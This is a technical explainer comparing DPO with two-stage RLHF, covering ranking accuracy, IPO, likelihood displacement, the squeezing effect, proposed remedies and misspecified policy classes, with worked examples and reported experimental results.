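The DPO loss on a preference pair depends only on how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The loss doesn't determine either probability on its own. In the earlier worked pair, the policy had raised the chosen response's log-probability by 1 and lowered the rejected one's by 0.5, which gave a loss of 0.621 at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that had lowered the two log-probabilities by 8.5 and 10 respectively would have the same loss, although the chosen response would be almost 5,000 times less likely than under the reference policy. Other responses, which don't appear in the loss for this pair, would have gained the probability that both lost.

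### Rejected responses that stay more likely

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of chosen to rejected by $e$, from 1:50 to about 1:18. A perfectly trained policy would therefore still produce the rejected response about 18 times as often as the chosen one, although 73% of people prefer the chosen one. More DPO training would not change this, because the margin already equals the reward gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio would instead grow by a factor of about 22,000, making the chosen response about 440 times as likely as the rejected one.

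Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often trained models put the two responses in the right order. Their *ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which counts a pair as correct if the chosen response has gained more than the rejected one relative to the reference policy. They also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy satisfies

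$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table gives their results on a validation set from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with rated answers. The idealised figures are medians over a range of values of $\beta$.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised | Accuracy per token | Idealised, per token |
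|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The last two models were trained with RLHF rather than DPO, so the low scores are not specific to DPO. Response length explains part of the problem, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and people often choose the longer response. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens raises accuracy to just above chance, but nobody samples from a model that way, so the practical meaning of the corrected accuracy is unclear.

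The gap to the idealised figures is harder to interpret. The idealised policy is trained on the same pairs it is tested on, whereas the training data of many of these models are undocumented. The calculation also depends on how strong the preferences are. Where all raters agreed, the team replaced $\alpha = 1$ with a value just below 1, which still implies a very large reward gap and lets the optimal policy reverse almost any ordering. The team acknowledges that one person's choice is not evidence that everyone would choose the same response.

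In a second experiment, the team trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and checked how they ranked the training pairs, so it was clear that the models had been trained on the pairs they ranked. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but by the point of lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly had switched to the right order. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

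They also calculate how far the loss must fall before the policy corrects a misranked pair. If the reference policy's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. If the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5, $c$ is 3.9. At $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is then 0.52, not far below the starting loss of 0.693. At $\beta = 1$ it is 0.020, while the loss on this pair at the exact optimum is 0.313. The log-probabilities of long responses can differ by much more. With $c = 47$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to fall below 0.01.

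A policy with poor ranking accuracy can still be good, because it generates its own response instead of choosing between the two recorded ones, and that response may be better than both. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses from the Pythia model against a baseline. Both measures rose early in training, but once the weights had moved far from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

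### Why single labels push the margin towards infinity

When all the votes on a pair agree, the pair has no finite best margin, as with Bradley-Terry scores. This is always the case for a pair with only one label.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences approach certainty. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy never produces the losing response, however large $\beta$ is. Small samples can make preferences look certain when they are not. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the correct reward gap is 1.39, but three votes will all go to A about half the time.

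In DPO, a larger $\beta$ still makes training on such a pair slow down sooner, but it does not give the pair a finite optimum.

An explicit reward model has the same problem in principle, since it minimises the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so its rewards stay finite. In the second stage, $\beta$ can then control how far the policy moves from the reference model, because the KL penalty is weighed against finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

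This argument concerns how the two methods are used in practice rather than their losses. If DPO training stops when the margin on a pair is 3, the ratio of the two probabilities is the same as in the optimal policy for an explicit reward gap of 3. But a developer who trains a separate reward model can decide when to stop fitting it and, independently, how far to move the policy. The KL penalty in that second stage also applies to whatever the policy generates. A DPO developer has to rely on early stopping or a different loss.

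### IPO and its finite target

The loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimisation (IPO), comes from a more general objective. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that supplies the alternatives and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ turns a probability into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. IPO leaves the probability as it is. The reward of a response is then its average chance of beating an alternative, the quantity behind the Borda count, and it cannot exceed 1.

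To train on recorded pairs without a reward model, let $h$ be the policy's log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the chosen response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. IPO uses each pair in both orders. With the winner first, the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$, and with the loser first it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant, a single squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

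The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives an equivalent version of the loss in which the DPO margin $\beta h$ has a target of 1/2. A pair with one label therefore has a finite optimum that $\beta$ controls. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of the chosen response by $e^5$, or about 148, and a larger increase raises the loss.

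The same coefficient has different effects in the DPO and IPO losses. If 73.1% of labels favour A over B and these are the only responses, the optimal margin is 1 for DPO and 0.23 for IPO. If the labels are unanimous, it is infinite for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. IPO's optimal margin therefore depends less on whether a strong majority is 95% or 100%, but it is not on the Bradley-Terry scale, even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

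IPO avoided DPO's overfitting in the original experiments, which used small problems with only a few possible responses, but it did worse than DPO in a comparison on a language model by Yang and colleagues. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, and IPO had 20.4%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points out that IPO keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities close to the reference ratio but does not constrain either probability to stay close to its reference value.

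### Whether equivalence requires the right ranking

By Yang and colleagues' theorem, DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy favours the chosen response. The pair with reference probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 does not meet this condition at $\beta = 1$, so DPO should have a different optimum from RLHF here.

Their proof, in an appendix, starts from the RLHF optimum for a pair that violates the condition. They shift some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, calculate that the DPO loss falls, and conclude that the RLHF optimum does not minimise that loss. But the calculation includes only the comparisons that the chosen response won. If people choose at Bradley-Terry frequencies with a reward gap of $\Delta r$, the other response wins a fraction $\sigma(-\Delta r)$ of the comparisons. The average push towards the chosen response is then $\sigma(\Delta r)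 - \sigma(m)$, the true preference probability minus the predicted one. It is zero only at $m = \Delta r$, which is the margin of the RLHF optimum however the reference policy ranks the two responses. A margin wider than $\Delta r$ lowers the loss on the comparisons that the chosen response won, but raises the average loss over all comparisons. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the population loss with both orders and prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under the Bradley-Terry model, with no condition on the ranking.

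The faulty step also never uses the fact that the pair violates the condition. It relies on the margin at the RLHF optimum being equal to $\Delta r$, so the same calculation would lower the loss for a pair that satisfies the condition. This contradicts the other half of the theorem, where Yang and colleagues argue that the RLHF optimum does minimise the DPO loss, so the "if and only if" fails. The calculation actually describes how the margin grows without bound when labels are one-sided, which affects both correctly and wrongly ranked pairs, and explicit reward models too.

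Their measurements are more useful than the theorem. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, they estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition, so the optimal policy would leave those pairs in the wrong order. That implies a much lower accuracy than the idealised 93% to 99% above, largely because the assumed preferences differ. The reward gap in their estimate averages only 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry means the better response wins 50.5% of the time. Their exact figure is therefore doubtful, but many long responses would stay in the wrong order under any plausible preferences, because the reference policy's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 47 and even a reward gap of 1 would shift them by only 10.

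They also claim that DPO can get trapped, because the gradient weakens as a wrongly ranked pair approaches the point where its ranking would switch. At that point, the gradient's weight is $\sigma(-\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.40 for $c = 3.9$, which is hardly small enough to trap DPO, and 0.009 for $c = 47$, which in practice may well be.

To test the effect of a poor starting point, the researchers fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20% of the data and then trained it on the rest. From this reference policy, DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 17.2%. Their own loss, which requires an extra margin for every pair and the largest margin for pairs that are improbable under the reference policy, reached 27.6%. Developers therefore have good reason to avoid such a reference policy or to use a loss that depends less on it. But the experiment doesn't show whether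 DPO and two-stage RLHF are equivalent, because it includes no policy trained by RLHF, whose KL penalty would keep that policy close to the same poor reference.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.4 on average and that of chosen responses by 11.9. The gap between them widened by 14.5, which lowers the loss, but a typical chosen response became about 150,000 times less likely. This fall in the probability of chosen responses is called *likelihood displacement*.

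Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace the worst cases of likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response, to pairs whose two responses are similar. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply increase the probability of "Yes".

A toy model shows how this can happen. A language model computes a vector that represents the text so far, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a vector for each token to get that token's score. Suppose the hidden state and the token vectors are single numbers, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 2 for "Yes". When the hidden state is −1, the scores are 2, 1 and −2, and the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, which is +1. When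 the hidden state reaches +1, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", up from 0.37 times, so the margin has improved by 2 at $\beta = 1$. But "No" has fallen to 5% and "Yes" has risen to 94%, because increasing the hidden state favours tokens with higher numbers, and "Yes" has the highest.

Real training also changes the token vectors, which favours "No" directly, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Each response's hidden states are summed over its token positions, and the score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. When the score is high, lowering the probability of the rejected response is likely to lower that of the chosen one too.

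"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" describes an experiment that used DPO to make models better at refusing unsafe requests. In many of the preference pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma 2B IT initially refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after training. Mislabelling did not cause these failures, since each label marked the better response. Removing the pairs with high length-adjusted CHES scores, which measure how similarly the model represents the two responses, prevented the fall in refusals.

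### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give another explanation, which concerns rejected responses that are already very unlikely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and training lowers the probability of the last one. A gradient step on the log-probability of the rejected token lowers its score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 80%, 13.9%, 6.2% and 0.02%. The rejected token lost only 0.08 percentage points, so almost all of the most likely token's ten-point gain came from the two tokens in between. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

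If the chosen and rejected responses were single tokens after the same text, DPO would not shift probability from the chosen response to the model's most likely output. The upward push on the chosen token would cancel the effect of the downward push on the rejected token for all tokens outside the pair. But once two long responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, and the two pushes no longer cancel at each position. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, lowering the rejected response's probability then affects other contexts too, including those in the chosen response. In the run by Mouiche and Bahi, the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9, while those of the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all fell.

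DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows, which should limit the damage from such easy pairs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, finds that this is often not enough, because the part of the gradient that comes from the rejected response can remain large even though the loss on an easy pair is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the problem to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the downward updates grow fastest.

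The squeezing explanation attributes the problem to pairs whose rejected response is very unlikely, while the similarity explanation attributes it to pairs whose two responses are nearly the same. These are usually different pairs, because a near-copy of a good answer is usually about as likely as the original, and a very unlikely rejected response may have little in common with the chosen one. Both explanations can be right, so a developer who looks for only one kind of pair may miss the other.

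Once displacement starts, it seems to continue. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs (passes over the data). Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell during the first epoch, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. Output quality also declined. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the policy's summaries to the untrained model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The experiment used a very small $\beta$ of 0.01, which allows a large drift, so the 99.63% figure may not carry over to settings that allow less drift. Still, it suggests that developers who see chosen probabilities falling should not expect further training to restore them.

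### Why the KL penalty permits it, and when it is harmless

The KL penalty in the original objective should discourage this drift, but the DPO loss does not enforce that penalty for every response. Pipano and colleagues write the penalty as a sum over responses of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, f(t)$, where $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f(t) = t\log t$. Summed over all possible responses, it is smallest when every $t$ is 1. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, probability can move to responses outside the data without adding to the penalty, and $t\log t$ is smallest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, every optimal policy for the restricted objective gives each response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability.

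The condition is easy to meet because the data contain only two responses to a prompt, and an astronomical number of others are possible. The theorem describes optimal policies, not the path that training takes, so it shows only that the loss is compatible with displacement. The squeezing effect and similarity between responses help to explain why training leads to it.

Sometimes a chosen response ought to become less likely. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, people prefer B to C, but the optimal policy lowers B's probability from 0.300 to 0.173 because A is better than both. Displacement is harmless when the probability goes to responses that are as good or better, including rewordings of the chosen one. Any single long response has a tiny probability anyway, so losing it costs little if close equivalents replace it. The danger is that the probability goes to responses with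 the opposite meaning, as in the refusal experiment. Neither the margin nor the chosen response's log-probability distinguishes these cases, so a developer has to read what the policy now writes. (How far policies drift towards responses outside the data is a question for both methods.)

### Penalties, supervised terms and other divergences

The most direct remedy is to penalise the fall itself. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts an extra term from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy:

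$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[h - \lambda\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

The two policies compared at the start of this section both had a loss of 0.62. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty raises the loss to 1.10 for the policy that lowered the two log-probabilities by 8.5 and 10, and leaves it at 0.62 for the policy that raised the log-probability of the chosen response. However, it also penalises the justified fall of B in the three-response example, so the optimum of the penalised loss is no longer the RLHF optimum, and $\lambda$ is an extra coefficient to tune.

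Another common remedy adds a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which rewards the policy for reproducing the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) studied a version that divides log-probabilities by response length. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about answers to questions on company filings. The chosen responses kept roughly their reference probability, and more than 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected responses. By the end of training, the average token of a rejected response was about a million times less likely than under the reference policy, measured with the compressed weights used in training.

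Yuan then tested three tasks. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 points at extracting details from filings, by 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories, a task with no examples in the preference data. The result shows that a model can lose an ability while its chosen responses stay as likely as before. It does not show that the supervised term failed, or which part of the loss function caused the losses in accuracy, because there was no run without that term.

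Mouiche and Bahi compared several other remedies on the small Pythia model. "Extended SFT", which Ren and Sutherland proposed, fine-tunes the model on both responses in each pair before DPO, so that the rejected ones start out less unlikely. DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected term for all pairs, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the downward push on a rejected response once it has become very unlikely. The figures are changes in log-probability, and the margin is measured before multiplying by $\beta$.

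| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The three methods at the bottom limit either the margin or the push on rejected responses, and they nearly eliminate the fall in probability. IPO does so even though its loss fixes only a ratio, probably because training pushes less once the ratio reaches its target. A better starting point did not help here. One run on a model this small is weak evidence for ranking the methods, especially since the researchers developed one of them.

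Pipano and colleagues instead change the divergence, because their analysis implies that $f$ must not have its minimum below $t = 1$. They replace $t\log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at exactly 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, looks like DPO with $\beta$ divided by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each response. If a chosen response's probability falls to half its reference value, its effective $\beta$ doubles. Chosen probabilities still fell on average, but much less, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first epoch kept falling throughout.

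After four epochs, SquaredPO's summaries beat the untrained model's 51.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for DPO's. But 51.0% is barely better than no training, and DPO's best result, after one epoch, was 51.8%. On this task, the new divergence mainly protected the model from overtraining, and stopping after one epoch would have done the same. The condition on $f$ is necessary for preventing displacement, but Pipano and colleagues do not prove that meeting it is enough.

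Another approach is to filter the preference pairs without changing the loss. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that experiments by Razin and colleagues showed that removing pairs with high CHES scores can work better than adding a supervised term. They object that filtering also discards whatever the model could learn from those pairs, and that near-identical pairs can carry the most precise information in a dataset. Their alternative makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the successful directions into an update. A change that lowers both probabilities fails this check, even though it can reduce the DPO loss.

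## When a limited model or little data makes the two methods disagree

DPO and two-stage RLHF can disagree if the policy cannot represent the optimum, even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. A model's *policy class* is the set of policies that its parameters can produce. The class is *misspecified* if it does not contain the optimal policy, and a reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

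### The closest reward that the policy can express

Every policy has an implicit reward, so a policy class corresponds to a set of rewards. Gopalan and colleagues picture this set as a surface in the space of all possible rewards. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface by minimising

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

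where $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times that labelers compared the pair. Pukdee and colleagues derived the same kind of compromise for choices that no set of scores can explain. In this case the right scores exist, but the policy cannot express them.

If the policy can make every term in the sum zero, the counts don't affect the result. When a limited policy fits one pair better, it may fit another worse, and the most frequently compared pairs have the most influence.

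Two-stage RLHF makes a different compromise. If the reward model has learned the true reward, the second stage searches the policy class for the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty. This objective weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so how many times each pair was compared no longer matters. The reference policy is in the class and has no penalty, so the chosen policy's expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, which DPO does not guarantee.

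### Three responses and one adjustable number

Gopalan and colleagues prove this with an example small enough to solve by hand. It can use the familiar responses A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter $t$:

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{-t}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(B) = \frac{e^{t}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(C) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 + e^{t} + e^{-t}$$

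At $t = 0$ this is the reference policy, with an expected reward of 1. Increasing $t$ makes B more likely and A less likely relative to C, and decreasing $t$ does the reverse. No value of $t$ makes both A and B more likely relative to C, although people prefer both of them to C.

Let $\beta = 10$, and suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. The log-odds that people prefer B to C are 1, and the DPO margin for this pair is $10t$, so DPO sets $t$ to about 0.1. The probabilities become 30.1% for A, 36.7% for B and 33.2% for C. Training has made A, the best response, less likely and lowered the expected reward to $2 \times 0.301 + 0.367 = 0.968$.

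For small $t$, the expected reward is about $1 - t/3$ and the KL divergence is about $t^2/3$. With the true reward, RLHF maximises $-t/3 - 10t^2/3$, which gives $t = -0.05$ and an expected reward of about 1.017. Without the approximation, $t$ is −0.053 and the expected reward is 1.018. The explicit reward model has a separate score for each response, so with unlimited data it can learn A's reward even if comparisons with A are a tiny share of the total.

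Solving the DPO loss for other mixtures of pairs shows how much the counts matter.

| Method and data | $t$ | Probability of A | Expected reward | Minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, almost only B with C | 0.100 | 30.1% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 34.8% | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| DPO, almost only A with B | −0.050 | 35.0% | 1.017 | 1.009 |
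| DPO, almost only A with C | −0.200 | 40.2% | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 35.1% | 1.018 | 1.009 |

When nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but too far, so the KL penalty exceeds the gain in reward.

DPO moves in the wrong direction only if the data are quite lopsided. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons of B against C must make up more than about 65% of the data. Drawing both responses from the reference policy would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would then do almost as well as RLHF. The example therefore shows a risk of using datasets whose responses come from other sources.

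The general theory behind the example assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near the reference, but developers usually set $\beta$ well below 1. In this example, a small $\beta$ makes the failure worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, when almost all comparisons are between B and C, DPO produces B nearly every time, for an expected reward of 1.00, while RLHF produces A nearly every time, for an expected reward of 2.00. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO's expected reward is 1.97.

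### AuxDPO

The correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose starts from the fact that a limited policy cannot respond to every feature of the reward. Near the reference policy, adding an offset $\delta$ to the reward leaves the RLHF solution unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are −1, 1 and 0, so the condition holds whenever A and B have the same offset. The true rewards can then be split into two parts:

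$$(2,\,1,\,0) = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

The first part is the implicit reward of the policy with $t = -0.05$, the approximate RLHF solution. The second part satisfies the condition, so it doesn't affect that solution, but it does explain why people prefer B to C. DPO goes wrong because it can fit that preference only by increasing $t$.

AuxDPO gives every response in the training data its own adjustable offset and adds the offsets to the DPO margin:

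$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)$$

Training adjusts the policy and the offsets together and penalizes violations of the condition above. In the example, the offsets account for B beating C, and the comparisons of A with B then fix $t$ at −0.05, even if those comparisons are rare.

The team compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive on models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One test used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers each. The team trained the models on one of two datasets. The first was made of preference pairs built from MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct answer as the chosen response, and the second was UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after training.

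| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

On law questions, DPO training on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. In a second test, which checked whether models scored the chosen response above the rejected one, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, but lost to IPO in one. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable. The theory predicts this, since a model with fewer adjustable parameters is more misspecified.

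It is less clear that the theory explains the gains when all the parameters are trainable. A model with billions of parameters usually has linearly independent gradients for the few responses in a training batch, so only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and with zero offsets AuxDPO is the same as DPO. For large models, the implementation enforces the condition only loosely and stops the offsets from shrinking to zero, so the offsets may help in some other way, perhaps as regularisation. The language-model experiments also don't include a policy trained by two-stage RLHF, so they show that AuxDPO improves on DPO but not that it reaches the RLHF solution.

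### Whether the policy or the reward model is too weak

The reward model has been perfect so far, but Shi and colleagues also consider a misspecified one, which gives four cases. They measure each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty, and assume unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
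|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | A tie if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

They prove the claims in the second and third rows with two mirror-image examples. Suppose A and B each have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy is uniform, so its value is 0.67.

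With the single parameter $t$, a policy can avoid C only by committing to A or B. RLHF does this and reaches a value of 0.89. DPO stays at the reference policy because the comparisons with C push $t$ equally hard in both directions, and committing to A would also imply that people prefer A to B, which they don't.

In the opposite case, the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must give C the average of the scores for A and B. The best fit then gives all three the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and its value stays at 0.67. DPO finds the optimal policy, which splits almost all its probability between A and B and has a value of 0.96.

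The third row could matter when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion.

When both models are misspecified but can express the same rewards, they fit the data the same way and the methods tie, as Swamy and colleagues found. When one can express more than the other, neither method always wins. In one example that proves this, the reward model can express only a single reward, which wrongly puts B below C. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because the wrong reward happens to make the policy favour A. In another, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO by exaggerating the rewards, but the difference in value is only about 0.000005. These examples don't show how large the gap would be for a real model.

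### Why new comparisons do not always close the gap

In online DPO, the policy generates new pairs during training, and people or a reward model compare them. The comparisons concentrate on the responses the policy currently produces, which changes the weights in DPO's projection.

This can help a lot. The one-parameter policy is again an example, with $\beta = 1$, $t$ between −2 and 2, and rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for A, B and C. If all pairs are equally common, ordinary DPO produces A 59% of the time, because the comparisons of B with C limit how far it can lower B's probability. RLHF gets the same result if its reward model has the same restrictions as the policy. In online DPO, the policy produces B less and less often, so comparisons of B with C become rare and A's probability rises to 87%, the highest the policy class allows.

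Giving A and B both a reward of 12 does not help DPO. With the true reward, RLHF settles on one of them and reaches a value of 9.9, while ordinary DPO stays at the reference policy, with a value of 8. Online DPO also ends up at the reference policy, because whenever the policy favours A, new comparisons of A with B come out even and pull it back. People choose A over C more than 99.999% of the time, but they would do so nearly as often if the reward gap were 6 instead of 12. RLHF uses the size of the gap directly, whereas the DPO gradient contains only the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

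Shi and colleagues also tried PILAF, a sampling method meant to make online DPO follow the RLHF objective. Some of its pairs are sampled from the policy as usual. In the others, one response comes from an exaggerated version of the policy and the other from a version closer to the reference. They prove that this makes DPO's gradient match the gradient of the RLHF objective, apart from an error that can become large when the rewards are large or the policy fits them badly. Both conditions hold in the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, where they found numerically that PILAF ends at the same poor solution as ordinary DPO.

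### Why a policy has more to learn than a reward model

The case in the second row of the table, where only the policy is too weak, may be more common than the case in the third. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy needs to learn something more complicated than a reward model of the same size does. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so its probabilities must reflect how well each beginning is likely to turn out.

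For a language model, the optimal policy chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\beta\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If $y_t$ ends the response, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. Otherwise,

$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\!\big(q^*(s \mid x, y_{\le t})/\beta\big)\big]$$

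where $s$ is the next token. This is a value function, a kind of average of the rewards of all possible continuations that gives more weight to the better ones. It depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

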